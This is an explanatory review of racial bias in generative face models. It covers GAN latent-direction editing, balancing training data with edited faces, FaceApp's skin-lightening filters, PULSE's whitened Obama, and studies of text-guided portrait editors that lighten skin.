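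In the first stage of training, the generator learns to draw realistic faces and to reproduce photographs from their measurements. The second stage adds the encoder for whole photographs. When the researchers trained everything at once, the images were unsatisfactory. To edit a new photograph, they encode it, replace one block and generate the image. They can first adjust the generator to that photograph, because otherwise the reconstruction looks like a somewhat different person.

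According to figures that Yucer and colleagues cite, FFHQ is 69% White and 4% African, and CelebA-HQ is over 70% White and less than 10% African. To make their training photographs more varied, they used an earlier GAN method to transform all 30,000 CelebA-HQ photographs from "Caucasian" to "African", then removed poor images from the original and transformed sets by hand. This left 26,513 images, of which 17,861 were original and 8,652 transformed.

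The transformed images make dark skin more common, but they may also make it harder to separate skin tone from other features. A method that transfers racial features changes skin, nose and lips together, so a third of the training images with measurements would have these features in a fixed combination. Based on Träuble and colleagues' result, a generator trained on correlated features will tend to mix them.

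### How well the separate controls worked

Yucer and colleagues compared their generator with ConfigNet, the earlier system they built on. ConfigNet learned its controls from computer-rendered 3D faces, whose exact parameters are known. The researchers judged realism by the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the statistics of two sets of images are more alike. Their generator scored 28.64 on reconstructed photographs, against ConfigNet's 33.41, and 39.55 on random faces, against 43.05.

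To test how well they could control each colour attribute, they encoded 1,000 FFHQ photographs and made two versions of each photograph per attribute, for example one with blond hair and one with black. A separate classifier scored both versions. With perfect control, it would score the first version 1 and the second 0 on the intended attribute, and score both the same on the others. The scores generally moved in the right direction, and the other attributes changed little. Control was best for blond hair, brown hair and skin type 5, which is dark on the Fitzpatrick scale, and worst for black hair and skin type 1, the lightest. The researchers attributed the low scores to the classifier, whose training photographs included very few people with type 1 skin.

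The small change in other attributes is limited evidence that the rest of the face stays the same, because the researchers trained the classifier on skin and hair colour. The test can show that a skin edit doesn't change hair colour, but it isn't designed to detect changes in the nose, mouth or apparent age.

The example pictures revealed side effects that the test missed. Edits that darkened the skin tended to add glasses, and blond hair came with a more feminine face. The researchers attribute the glasses to the large number of people wearing them in FFHQ, and they link the feminine faces to the blond women who appear in 17% of the CelebA-HQ photographs. The number of people with glasses explains why the generator adds glasses easily, but only a link between glasses and dark skin in the training images could explain why it adds them to dark faces in particular.

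They also found darker skin harder to control than lighter skin, although the classifier's skin score was highest for type 5. A high score shows that the classifier recognised the intended skin type, but it doesn't measure whether the change was smooth or whether the face kept its other features.

The shape controls mostly failed. An edit to one eye changed both eyes or neither, and in some cases the generator closed the eyes instead of narrowing them. Edits to the nose or lips also changed the pose, the shape of the face and how open the mouth was. Yucer and colleagues suggest that the shape measures may be too crude, that shape may be more closely tied to identity than colour is, or that StyleGAN2 may handle shape poorly.

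The layout of the code may be another reason. The blocks for the named features fill 506 of the 512 numbers and leave almost no room for pose, age, expression or the outline of the face. The generator still needs that information to redraw a photograph, and the large blocks for the eyes, nose and mouth probably hold it. Replacing the nose block with another person's would then also copy part of that person's pose.

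### What a list of parts leaves out

Suppose a recognition model does badly on Liang and colleagues' East Asian versions. Their six versions can't show which feature causes the errors. If the separate controls worked perfectly, an auditor could find out by changing the eyes, the skin and the nose one at a time, without having to decide what counts as East Asian.

But these five features are a small part of what people see in a face. They leave out hair texture, cheekbones, eyebrows, the jaw and the outline of the face. Each shape feature also relies on a yes-or-no label, so the networks learned to separate big noses from others, but the labels didn't train them to distinguish the many ways noses differ. A "narrow eyes" control is particularly crude because it has no setting for the fold of the upper eyelid, and a generator can produce narrow eyes by closing them, which isn't the change the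 researchers wanted.

Apparent ethnicity also depends on how features combine, so the same edit can change it for one face but not another. Suppose, as an invented example, that viewers give skin colour and eye shape a weight of 0.3 each and nose shape and hair 0.2 each, and assign a face to a category when the weights of its matching features add up to more than 0.5. Changing the skin colour to match gives a face with no other matching features a total of 0.3, so its category stays the same. If the eyes already match, the total is 0.6 and the category changes.

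An editor with separate controls therefore still needs viewers or a classifier to judge a face's apparent ethnicity after each change, and different viewers may weigh features differently. Yucer and colleagues don't need this judgment because they never ask for a category. Someone who needs a face that most people would place in a particular group does need it, and also has to choose which features to change. Two editors could change different features and both succeed, producing faces that have the same apparent ethnicity but little else in common.

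## Using attribute directions to balance training data

Engineers can use edited faces to train a classifier as well as to test one. If a gender classifier makes many mistakes on Black women because few of them appear in its training photographs, a generator could in principle generate more images of them, but face generators learn from collections that also contain few Black women.

### Why some faces are scarce

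Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020) measured the scarcity in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*. They generated 10,000 faces with a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, and used classifiers to label both these faces and the training photographs. For a yes-or-no label that applies to a share p of the faces, their imbalance score is

p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)).

The score is 0 if exactly half of the faces have the label and rises to 0.69 if all or none of them do. The shares in the last two columns follow from the scores, assuming natural logarithms.

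| Label | Score, FFHQ | Score, StyleGAN2 | Implied share, FFHQ | Implied share, StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.576 | 0.603 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Asian | 0.279 | 0.319 | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| White | 0.042 | 0.057 | 64% | 67% |

By these figures, the generator produced over a quarter fewer Black faces than it should have. The imbalance was larger when Tan and colleagues considered race and age together. They warn that their classifiers may be biased, so part of the shortfall could come from generated Black faces that the race classifier mislabelled.

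*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion, that generators preserve the racial makeup of their training data. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues trained a version of StyleGAN2 on three sets of 12,000 faces that were 80%, 50% and 20% Black, with the rest white. Crowd workers then labelled 1,000 faces from each generator, and 1,000 from a generator trained on FFHQ. In all four cases, the racial shares in the output were statistically indistinguishable from those in the training photographs.

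The two results are compatible. If 4% of faces are Black, a sample of 1,000 gives that share to within about 1.2 percentage points, so Maluleke and colleagues could not have detected a loss of 0.7 points. Thong and colleagues also found that StyleGAN3 closely reproduced FFHQ's mix of skin colours. Most of the scarcity of Black faces therefore comes from the training photographs, and training adds a little at most.

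A common setting makes it much worse. To get better-looking pictures, users often apply truncation, which pulls each code towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + γ(w − w̄).

Truncation changes nothing at γ = 1 and turns every face into the average face at γ = 0. Maluleke and colleagues found that the FFHQ generator's share of Black faces fell from 4% without truncation to 0% at γ = 0.5. The effect depends on which group is the majority, since the generator trained on mostly Black faces produced an even larger share of them under truncation. Users still have a reason to truncate, because raters preferred images made at γ = 0.5 to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons.

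Combinations of attributes are even rarer than single attributes. In *GANalyzer*, Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023) labelled 100,000 StyleGAN3 faces and found that more than 77% looked happy, but only about 2% were both happy and Black, and fewer than 1% were angry women. In a second sample of 10,000 faces, 3.6% were happy and Black. This difference is too large to be due to chance, so the two samples may have come from different generators or settings. The discriminator may also make the generator less likely to produce some combinations. Grissom and colleagues found that StyleGAN3's discriminator gave low scores to men with long hair, and the lowest to Black men with long hair.

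### Moving codes into the rare groups

If 2% of a GAN's faces are happy and Black, someone could generate 50,000 faces and keep the thousand or so that match. Tan and colleagues tried a version of this, sorting random latent codes by group without editing them, and the result was less balanced than when they edited the codes first. They think editing gives a more varied set of codes for the rare groups.

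Their full method starts with a direction in w for each attribute, found as in InterFaceGAN. To generate faces of Black women, for example, they move random codes onto the boundary for each of the two attributes and then 3 units past it on the desired side. They discard codes whose faces the classifiers still place in another group. They then fit a Gaussian mixture with ten components to the remaining codes, which lets them sample any number of new ones. They repeat this for every group and sample equally from each. They don't use projection because their attribute directions were already nearly perpendicular in w.

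The imbalance score for "Black" fell from 0.603 to 0.0003, and the score for race and gender together fell from 0.608 to 0.010. Part of this improvement comes from the evaluation method, since the same classifiers were used to filter the codes and to evaluate the result.

Fard and colleagues instead average the codes of all faces with a label, such as "Black", and strengthen that average within a code. The strength α decides how far the face moves:

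| α | Edited faces that still match the original person | White faces that a classifier now labels Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 84.7% | 16.2% |
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 29.2% | 98.4% |

At α = 2.5, nearly all the faces changed category and most stopped looking like the same person. The loss of identity matters little to an engineer who just needs more Black faces. Fard and colleagues also offer a version that ignores identity. It keeps only the main ways in which latent codes vary within the group, and it changed the label of more than 99% of White faces. Dropping the other variation also pulls the faces towards the group's average, so they probably differ less from one another.

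The average "Black" code produced a man's face. Editing faces towards "Black" made classifiers label more of them male and angry, and fewer of them female and happy. To correct the gender shift, Fard and colleagues subtracted half of the average "Man" code, which works like projection except that they chose the amount by hand. This removed almost all of the link with gender, but they did not correct for anger. In one table they call the target "dark skin color", although the labels came from a race classifier and the edit also changes hairstyle and face shape.

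This method produced a set of 46,000 faces, 2,000 for each of 23 combinations such as "old Black woman". The set is 35% Black and 51% White, compared with 4% and 84% in the 10,000 unedited faces.

### Sampling a group directly

Rahimi, Ecabert and Marcel (2023), in *Toward responsible face datasets*, invert every picture in MORPH, a photograph collection with demographic labels, into StyleGAN3's w+ space. They avoid editing because, they argue, drawing random codes and then steering them towards a group lets errors build up.

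Groups overlap heavily in w+ space, so an autoencoder is trained to compress each code to 512 numbers and reconstruct it. A contrastive loss also trains it to place the compressed codes of people with the same label close together and those of people with different labels far apart, separately for gender, race and age group. A Gaussian mixture is then fitted to the compressed codes of each desired group, such as Hispanic women. To make a new face, the method draws a point from that group's mixture, expands it to a w+ code, and runs the generator.

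The researchers generated 1,000 faces for each gender and for each of three racial groups (White, Black and Latino). The FairFace classifier mostly assigned the faces to the intended groups. They left out Asian faces because MORPH contains too few of them. The method can therefore fill a gap in the generator's output only if enough labelled photographs of the missing group already exist.

Measured with a face recognition model, the generated people were also more alike than the real people in MORPH, though still different enough to tell apart. Each appears in only one picture, but a recognition model has to learn from several pictures of each person. Rahimi and colleagues suggest adding variations afterwards with an editing method, but this would bring back side effects.

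"Disentangled" has a narrower meaning here than in face editing. The groups form separate clusters in the compressed space, but a point in the Black cluster need not have a counterpart in the White cluster with the same nose, age or lighting.

### Giving each face a partner

In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky added 160,000 unedited GAN faces to a classifier's training photographs, which made the classifier less fair than training on the photographs alone. The generator had copied the correlations in the photographs, and perhaps strengthened them. To avoid this, the paper proposes generating the faces in pairs.

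"Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing" calls the attribute that a classifier should recognise the target, and the one that should not influence it the protected attribute. In its example, the target is a hat and the protected attribute is glasses. People often wear both outdoors, so a hat classifier may come to rely on glasses. Glasses would then be a shortcut, a feature the classifier uses only because it accompanies the right answer in training. If every face in the training data is paired with a similar face that has the same hat status but the opposite glasses status, glasses no longer help to predict hats.

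To find the partner, they fit one flat boundary for each attribute in the z space of a Progressive GAN, using 10,000 generated faces. Write n_t and n_g for the directions of the target and the protected attribute, each of length 1, and b_t and b_g for constants that place the boundaries. The scores of a code z are

s_t = n_t·z + b_t and s_g = n_g·z + b_g.

The partner z′ must have the same target score and the opposite protected score. If z′ = z + d, the two conditions are

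n_t·d = 0 and n_g·d = −2s_g.

A code has 512 numbers, so countless steps d satisfy both equations. The shortest one runs along the projected direction p = n_g − c n_t, where c is the cosine n_g·n_t. Setting d = kp satisfies the first condition for any k. For the second, n_g·p = 1 − c², so k = −2s_g/(1 − c²), and the partner is

z′ = z − (2s_g/(1 − c²)) (n_g − c n_t).

Take a code of two numbers, z = (1, 0.5), with n_t = (1, 0), n_g = (0.6, 0.8) and both constants 0. The hat score is 1 and the glasses score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the face has both. Here c = 0.6 and 1 − c² = 0.64, and the projected direction is (0, 0.8). The partner is

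z′ = (1, 0.5) − (2/0.64)(0, 0.8) = (1, −2).

The new code's hat score is still 1, and its glasses score is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Reflecting the original code across the glasses boundary would give (1, 0.5) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (−0.2, −1.1), which also has a glasses score of −1. But its hat score is −0.2, so the hat would have disappeared with the glasses.

Both pictures in a pair get the label that a classifier assigned to the first. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected the classifier to be less reliable on the second, which more often has a rare combination of attributes.

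### What the pairs achieved

The researchers trained classifiers for 26 CelebA attributes, first on the 162,770 real training photos alone and then with 160,000 generated pairs added. The protected attribute was gender expression, taken from CelebA's "male" label. They measured accuracy as average precision, which is 100 for a perfect classifier. They measured the gap between men and women as the difference, in percentage points, in how often the classifier missed an attribute that was present.

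| Target attributes | Accuracy, photographs only | Accuracy, with pairs | Gap, photographs only | Gap, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently labelled, such as hats and smiling | 83.9 | 83.0 | 16.7 | 13.9 |
| Labelled differently for men and women, such as "young" | 78.6 | 77.8 | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| Inconsistently labelled, such as "pale skin" and "big lips" | 66.3 | 65.2 | 21.5 | 16.5 |

The gap narrowed by 2 to 5 points, while accuracy fell by about 1 point. The uncertainty on each gap is 3.5 to 5 points either way, so the improvement is modest, although two other fairness measures moved in the same direction. Giving photographs of rarer groups more weight in training, a much simpler method, brought the average gap to 5.7 points, compared with 16.7 for the pairs. But it lowered accuracy by about 2 points more and skewed the predictions in the opposite direction.

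The researchers also used age and glasses as protected attributes, but not skin tone or race. They explain that manipulating faces along sensitive dimensions such as race can perpetuate stereotypes. The only skin-related attribute they used was "pale skin", as a target, and they often disagreed with CelebA's labels for it.

Two of their findings suggest when the method might work for race. The pairs helped most when the protected attribute was easier for a network to learn than the target, because a network tends to rely on the easier cue. Skin tone may well be such a cue, since it is visible all over the face. However, the pairs worked poorly when one group made up more than about 70% of the examples with the target attribute, leaving a gap of 23.9 points, against 14.9 for a method that learns a separate classifier for each group. Fard and colleagues' sample of 10,000 faces was above that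 threshold, since about 95% of the happy faces they labelled Black or White were White.

### How clean the edit must be

Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that the two images in a pair may differ in features other than the protected attribute. This is often harmless because both images have the same label. Suppose a smile classifier trains on 1,000 faces edited to have darker skin, half of them smiling, and the edit adds glasses to some, as Yucer and colleagues saw in their own edits. If a quarter of the smiling faces and a quarter of the unsmiling faces gain glasses, that is 125 of each, so glasses are not correlated with smiling.

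If the edit adds glasses to 40% of the smiling faces and 10% of the others, perhaps because the generator associates smiles with sunny holiday pictures, there will be 200 smiling faces with glasses and 50 unsmiling ones. A classifier trained on these images could learn a new shortcut in place of the one the edits were meant to remove, because guessing "smiling" for every face with glasses would be right 80% of the time.

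An edit does more direct damage when it changes the attribute the classifier is learning. Fard and colleagues' edit towards "Black" made faces look less happy. If an engineer kept the label "happy" without correcting the expression, the classifier would learn to label neutral Black faces as happy. Projection guards against this only to the extent that flat boundaries separate attributes in the generator's latent space. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked how much a classifier's score for arched eyebrows changed between partners. It changed by 0.41 when the partner was a masculine face with arched eyebrows, a combination found in only 2.3% of the photographs, and by 0.09 when the partner was a feminine face without them, a common combination. Either the edit alters the eyebrows more in rare combinations or the classifier is less reliable there, and both would be problems for a method meant to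 produce rare faces.

An edit that changes only skin tone can be too narrow for balancing training data. It would break the link between skin tone and the label, but the new faces would be typical FFHQ faces with darker skin, as those in Balakrishnan and colleagues' grids may have been. For the classifier to learn about the people missing from its photographs, the nose, lips and hair need to change too, and differently for each face. The edit must therefore keep the target label fixed, but it can change other features much more freely. By contrast, a fairness test of whether skin tone itself causes errors needs all the other features to stay the same.

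Some newer methods randomise the remaining features instead of holding them still. *AIM-Fair* (2025) uses a language model to write prompts for face pictures that fix the target and the protected attribute and vary others, such as hair, glasses, make-up, pale skin and head pose. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (Zhang, 2024) first identifies attributes that could act as shortcuts, without extra labels. It then edits each one by a random amount while keeping the target unchanged, and trains the classifier to give the same answer regardless.

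People can also review the edits and discard bad ones. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), annotators checked image pairs in which a text-guided editor had changed a person's sex. Using a list of nine features that should differ, including facial hair, jawline and lip fullness, they rejected pairs in which the sex was wrong or other attributes had changed. A similar list for race would require deciding which lip or nose shapes belong to which group.

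### Recent tests

Shaik, Villarini and Argyriou (2025), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Facial Attribute Manipulation and Reconstruction*, trained a GAN on CelebA to recolour skin. They say the resulting data make recognition fairer, but they report no error rates for a recognition model, by skin tone or otherwise. Their measurements compare the edited pictures with the originals. The skin edits scored 0.934 on a similarity index whose maximum is 1, but an edit that changed nothing would have scored 1. Tan, Fard, Rahimi and their colleagues likewise did not train a classifier on their balanced faces and compare its errors across racial groups.

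Builders of balanced face sets have moved to other kinds of generator. *SynthFaces* trains a network to take a race, age and gender and produce the list of numbers that a face recognition model uses to describe an identity. A diffusion model then draws the face from those numbers. The network's identities covered 75% of the range of real identities, compared with 17% for StyleGAN's, but fewer of them looked realistic by a similar measure (35%, compared with 71% for StyleGAN's). Prompting a text-to-image model with each group's name gave fairly balanced labels but much less varied people.

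The faces generated by the *SynthFaces* network still reflected the imbalance in its training photographs. Among the 28,000 identities it first produced, near-duplicates were concentrated in the combinations of race and age that were rarest in those photographs. The researchers had to remove lookalikes from those groups, and about 15,000 identities remained after all the filters.

Even a varied set of synthetic faces may not improve fairness on real images. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews attempts to make deepfake detectors fairer with synthetic faces. It reports that models trained only on synthetic faces are less accurate than those trained on real ones, and that detectors can learn to rely on flaws specific to one generator. The same could happen with a balanced training set. If most of its real faces are White and most of its Black faces are synthetic,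 a model could learn to associate the generator's flaws with Black faces, and gains in fairness on the synthetic faces may disappear on real footage.

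## Photo tools that change skin tone or race unasked

Since 2017, users of quite different photo tools have repeatedly found that an edited selfie gave them lighter skin, although they only wanted to look more attractive or try on a suit. An engineer who balances training data can discard the edits that go wrong, but someone editing a selfie gets only one result, and it shows their own face.

### FaceApp's filters

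In 2017, the selfie-editing app FaceApp offered a "hot" filter that promised to make people more attractive. Users complained that it lightened their skin and radically changed their features, according to The FADER's *The CEO Of FaceApp Has Apologized For Its Skin-Whitening “Hot” Filter* (2017). The Independent reported that some users told the company the filter made them look more "European".

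FaceApp's founder, Yaroslav Goncharov, apologised for a filter that lightened skin and said the effect was "caused by the training set bias, not intended behaviour". The company renamed the filter "Spark" to remove the suggestion that lighter skin was more attractive, and promised a full fix. But the renamed filter still lightened skin, according to a Newsbeat report in the AI Incident Database.

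Another news report in the AI Incident Database took Goncharov's explanation to mean that the software had seen only pictures of white people. Biased labels would have been enough to make the filter lighten skin, even with equal numbers of light and dark faces. In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 light-skinned and 1,000 dark-skinned faces, and labellers call 40% of the light faces attractive but only 20% of the dark ones. Light faces then make up 400 of the 600 attractive faces (67%) but only 600 of the other 1,400 (43%). Any method that learns "attractive" by comparing the attractive faces with the rest will learn to lighten skin. Adding more photographs of dark-skinned people would not have fixed the filter if the labellers favoured light skin.

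In August 2017 FaceApp added four filters named "Black", "Asian", "Indian" and "Caucasian", then removed them after users condemned them as racist (Kilpatrick, 2017, *FaceApp Removes ‘Ethnicity Filters’ After User Backlash*). The filters changed skin and hair colour together, according to IBTimes UK's *FaceApp sparks furious backlash over 'ethnicity filters'*. Goncharov defended them to The Independent as "equal in all aspects", saying they had no positive or negative connotations and all used the same icon.

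This defence answers the complaint about the "hot" filter, which had ranked one skin colour above another, but not the new objections. Critics called the filters digital blackface, and Colorlines' *FaceApp Learns Nothing from Past Mistakes* objected that they gave people stereotyped skin and features. Users had chosen to change their ethnicity, so an edit that left other features unchanged would not have helped. A filter called "Asian" has to apply some idea of what an Asian face looks like to every user, even if it leaves their age and expression unchanged. Researchers who swap race to test software for discrimination have the same problem, though they do not sell the result as entertainment.

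FaceApp may have used a GAN, but this is not certain. NVIDIA, whose chips the company used, described the technology as "deep generative convolutional neural networks", a term that fits GANs but also other kinds of generator. In Wellesley College's *FaceApp Has Users Wondering About More than Their Future Looks*, an academic named Mawhorter bet that the app's ageing filter came from a GAN, but admitted to not knowing exactly. FaceApp is therefore weak evidence about latent directions, though it does show what can go wrong when software learns to edit faces from examples.

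### PULSE and the white Barack Obama

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that uses a GAN to turn a tiny, blurred portrait into a sharp one. At its most extreme, the method enlarges a 16×16-pixel image to 1024×1024, so each input pixel becomes 4,096 output pixels. The input contains no details of the eyes, lips or hair, and many different faces would shrink to the same 256 pixels.

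PULSE does not sharpen the blurred picture. It searches StyleGAN's latent space for a face that would look the same if someone shrank it. For a code z, the generator G draws a face, a function DS shrinks it, and the search tries to make

‖DS(G(z)) − blurred picture‖

smaller than a small tolerance. It starts from a random code and takes 100 steps, each in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest, which takes about five seconds.

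Most codes would not produce a realistic face, so Menon and colleagues keep PULSE's search on the surface of a sphere of radius √512, about 22.6. The squares of a random code's 512 numbers average about 1, so nearly all random codes have a length close to this radius. The search therefore only visits codes like those used to train the generator, which keeps the faces realistic. A penalty on improbable codes would instead pull the search towards the centre, where the probability density is highest but almost no random code falls.

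It also means the search mostly finds the kinds of faces the generator makes most often. If most of the sphere produces white faces, most random starting points lie among them, and the search stops once it finds a good enough match.

Menon and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were White and 10.1% were Black. Suppose a blurred portrait matches 10% of the Black faces and 2% of the White ones, because a White face in dim light can have the same average colours as a Black face in ordinary light. Matching Black faces would then make up 0.101 × 10% = 1.0% of the generator's output, and matching White faces 0.726 × 2% = 1.5%. A search that found matches in proportion to their frequency would return a White face 59% of the time, although a Black face is five times as likely to match the portrait. If only 4% of the generator's faces were Black, as Maluleke and colleagues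 found for a later version of StyleGAN, that figure would rise to 78%.

In June 2020 someone put a blurred but still recognisable picture of Barack Obama into Face Depixelizer, an online tool built on PULSE, and got a white man, as VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reported. The new face had blue eyes and brown hair, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Blurred pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also produced faces that looked white, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020).

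The original evaluation had not revealed the problem. Menon and colleagues tested PULSE on CelebA-HQ, whose faces are mostly light-skinned, and asked 40 people to rate how good the pictures looked on a scale of 1 to 5. PULSE scored 3.60 and the real photographs 3.74, but a sharp portrait of the wrong person can also score well on such a test.

### Whether the data or the search was to blame

PULSE's creators said the tool had probably inherited the bias from StyleGAN's training photographs. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued more generally that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed about the cause. He got more non-white faces from the same blurred picture of Obama by using the same StyleGAN model with his own search and different random starting points. He told The Verge that probably millions of faces fit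 the picture and all are equally "correct".

Menon and colleagues tested several explanations that would put the blame on their search:

- StyleGAN might place people of colour in unusual parts of the latent space, which the sphere excludes. Changing the sphere's radius did not seem to matter.
- The search might fail more often for some groups. On portraits from FairFace, the face collection balanced by race, it found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of White faces and 87% to 90% of faces from the other five groups.
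- The search might overlook suitable faces that are there to find. Running it from many random starting points did not seem to help.

White faces had the second-lowest success rate, so failed searches cannot explain why the results look white. Menon and colleagues point out that the rate measures only whether the search found some match, not how varied the matches were. Their experiment with random starting points seems to contradict Klingemann's, but neither is strong evidence about how often a white face would appear, because they describe their outcome without figures and Klingemann posted only a handful of pictures made from one portrait.

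Menon and colleagues concluded that the generator was the main cause, because it makes white faces far more often than others. The calculation above supports them, but it also supports part of Klingemann's argument. Returning one face and restricting the search to typical codes were both choices. A search can instead look for the best match regardless of how common the face is, or return several different matches to show the user how little the blurred picture determines. However, Menon and colleagues found that loosening the restriction generally led to unrealistic faces or images that were not faces.

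A balanced generator would make the invented faces white less often, but neither it nor a better search would recover Obama's actual face, because the input lacks the details.

Other critics thought the argument about data and search missed the point. Deborah Raji, who studies the accountability of AI systems, was astounded that nobody had tested the tool on people of colour before releasing it. O'Reilly's *Power, Harms, and Data* asks why the training set lacked Black faces if it needed more, and holds the people who chose the data and released the software responsible. LeCun, who had suggested that such bias matters less in an academic paper than in a product, later acknowledged that bias has several causes. His distinction between papers and products was weak, because the online tool let anyone use the research code within days of its becoming easy to run.

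### Editing portraits by written instruction

By 2026, many people were editing photographs by typing an instruction such as "make the person's hair red". The models that do this are mostly diffusion models or their close relatives, not GANs. They start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many small steps, guided by the text and the original photograph.

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested whether such editors leave a person's race and skin tone unchanged. They chose 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They wrote 20 instructions that did not mention race, skin tone or gender. Ten were about jobs (such as chief executive, cleaner or fashion model) and ten were about vulnerability (such as using a wheelchair or being 30 years older). Three publicly downloadable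 editors, FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, applied every instruction to every portrait, producing 5,040 edited pictures.

Two commercial AI models then compared each edited picture with the original. They scored the change in skin tone from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), with 3 for no change, and the change in apparent race from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Skin was lighter in 62% to 71% of pictures, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people.

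A race score of 3 or more, meaning that at least some features had changed ambiguously, was much less common:

| Editor | White | East Asian | Southeast Asian | Latino | Black | Middle Eastern | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1.3% | 9.6% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 18.5% |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.0% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 11.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.7% | 5.4% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 6.7% | 12.1% | 8.8% |

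All three editors, including FLUX.2-dev, changed White people's apparent race least, but they differed in which group they changed most. The examples suggest that skin and other features changed together. When one editor made a Black woman in her thirties look like a chief executive, her skin went from deep brown to medium tan and her hair texture changed. An Indian man in his fifties, edited to look like a surgeon, came out with lighter skin and a narrower nose.

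### How far to trust the lightening rates

The scoring method probably overstates how often skin got lighter. The formula Seo and colleagues printed averages the two models' scores and rounds halves up. A picture scored 3 (no change) by one model and 4 (slight lightening) by the other therefore counted as lighter, while a picture scored 3 and 2 (slight darkening) counted as unchanged. The models also received the race of the person in the original portrait, which could have influenced their scores. Schumann and colleagues noted that people judge skin tone partly by perceived race, and a model trained on human judgments may have learned to do the same.

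Seo and colleagues checked the scores with 30 people, with three rating each picture. On the same 500 pictures, the three editors' average skin scores were 3.46 to 3.64 from the AI judges and 3.18 to 3.22 from people, who saw about a third as much lightening. The human scores also differed significantly between racial groups, and between White subjects and everyone else. The evidence for unequal treatment is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 62% to 71%.

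Even the comparison between racial groups uses only 12 portraits per group. Seo and colleagues present the rates as a diagnosis of these editors, not an estimate for all portraits, and recommend measuring skin colour directly in future. A direct measurement would still be affected by changes in lighting, for example if an editor put an executive in a bright office.

Seo and colleagues describe a tendency for faces to become lighter or more White-looking when the instruction doesn't specify the person's appearance. They don't name a cause, and say that identifying one would require varying the training data and the way the model generates pictures. PULSE shows that such a drift can come from how often a model produces each kind of face, but nobody has shown that it did so here.

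### Describing the person in the instruction

Seo and colleagues tested whether an editor keeps someone's appearance better when the prompt describes it. They had an AI model write a short description of each face, covering skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features but avoiding racial labels, and put it before the editing instruction. One description asked the editor to keep a woman's "deep brown skin with warm undertones", round face, broad nose, full lips and braids.

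With FLUX.2-dev, the race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. The skin score fell by 0.72, 0.68 and 0.03 respectively. The edits also followed the instruction less closely, scoring 0.43 points lower on a five-point scale.

The race figures are inconsistent. The scale starts at 1, and FLUX.2-dev averaged 1.62 without the descriptions, so the descriptions could have lowered the average by at most 0.62. Yet the reductions for the seven groups average 0.87. Human raters also saw less change in identity when the instruction included a description, so a reduction is credible, but not one of the reported size.

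Seo and colleagues also object to asking users to describe their features as a remedy, because it leaves the extra work to the people whose faces the editors alter most. A White user can type "make me look like a politician" and expect to stay White, while a Black user has to list her features first.

### Hair edits and skin tone

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested more ordinary requests, such as a new hair colour, a hat or a turned head. The study used about 1,000 celebrity photographs from two collections and gave each of six editors four instructions in a row for each photograph, producing about a million pictures. For every edit, an AI model recorded the hair colour, hair type, hairstyle, moustache, beard, hat, glasses and head position before and after. Any unrequested change counted as an over-edit.

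The editors made about 25 over-edits per 100 instructions on average. A request for a bob cut often also straightened the hair, which Nair and colleagues attribute to bobs and straight hair appearing together in the training pictures. Dark-skinned men had the most over-edits in nearly every test. These are the figures for hair instructions, with the group that came second:

| Editor | Over-edits per 100 instructions, dark-skinned men | Next-worst group |
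|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 32.1 | 15.3 (dark-skinned women) |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | 33.3 | 17.0 (light-skinned men) |
| Kontext-Pro | 38.5 | 20.9 (dark-skinned women) |
| Bagel-Edit | 38.7 | 23.2 (light-skinned women) |
| Qwen-Edit | 49.9 | 28.5 (light-skinned women) |
| Flux-Dev | 106.7 | 76.9 (light-skinned men) |

Nair and colleagues found that the instructions with the largest gaps between groups were nearly always about hair. For all six editors, requests for curly hair, brown hair and a Fu Manchu moustache were among the ten with the largest skin tone gaps, and dark-skinned people had more over-edits each time.

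Some of this gap may come from the AI model that recorded the changes. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time, but it was poor at recognising hair that is neither clearly straight nor clearly curly, such as a buzz cut. Annotators marked such hair as having no type in 96 cases, and the model did the same in only two of them. If it labelled a man's very short hair straight in one picture and curly in the next, it would record an over-edit that never happened, and this would affect men with cropped hair most. The group of dark-skinned men was also small, with 95 photographs of 16 people.

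The evaluation doesn't show whether the editors lightened anyone's skin, because skin colour was not among the eight recorded features. Nose and lip shape were not recorded either. Nair and colleagues measured identity with a face recognition model, and by that measure only Flux-Dev performed consistently worse on dark-skinned people.

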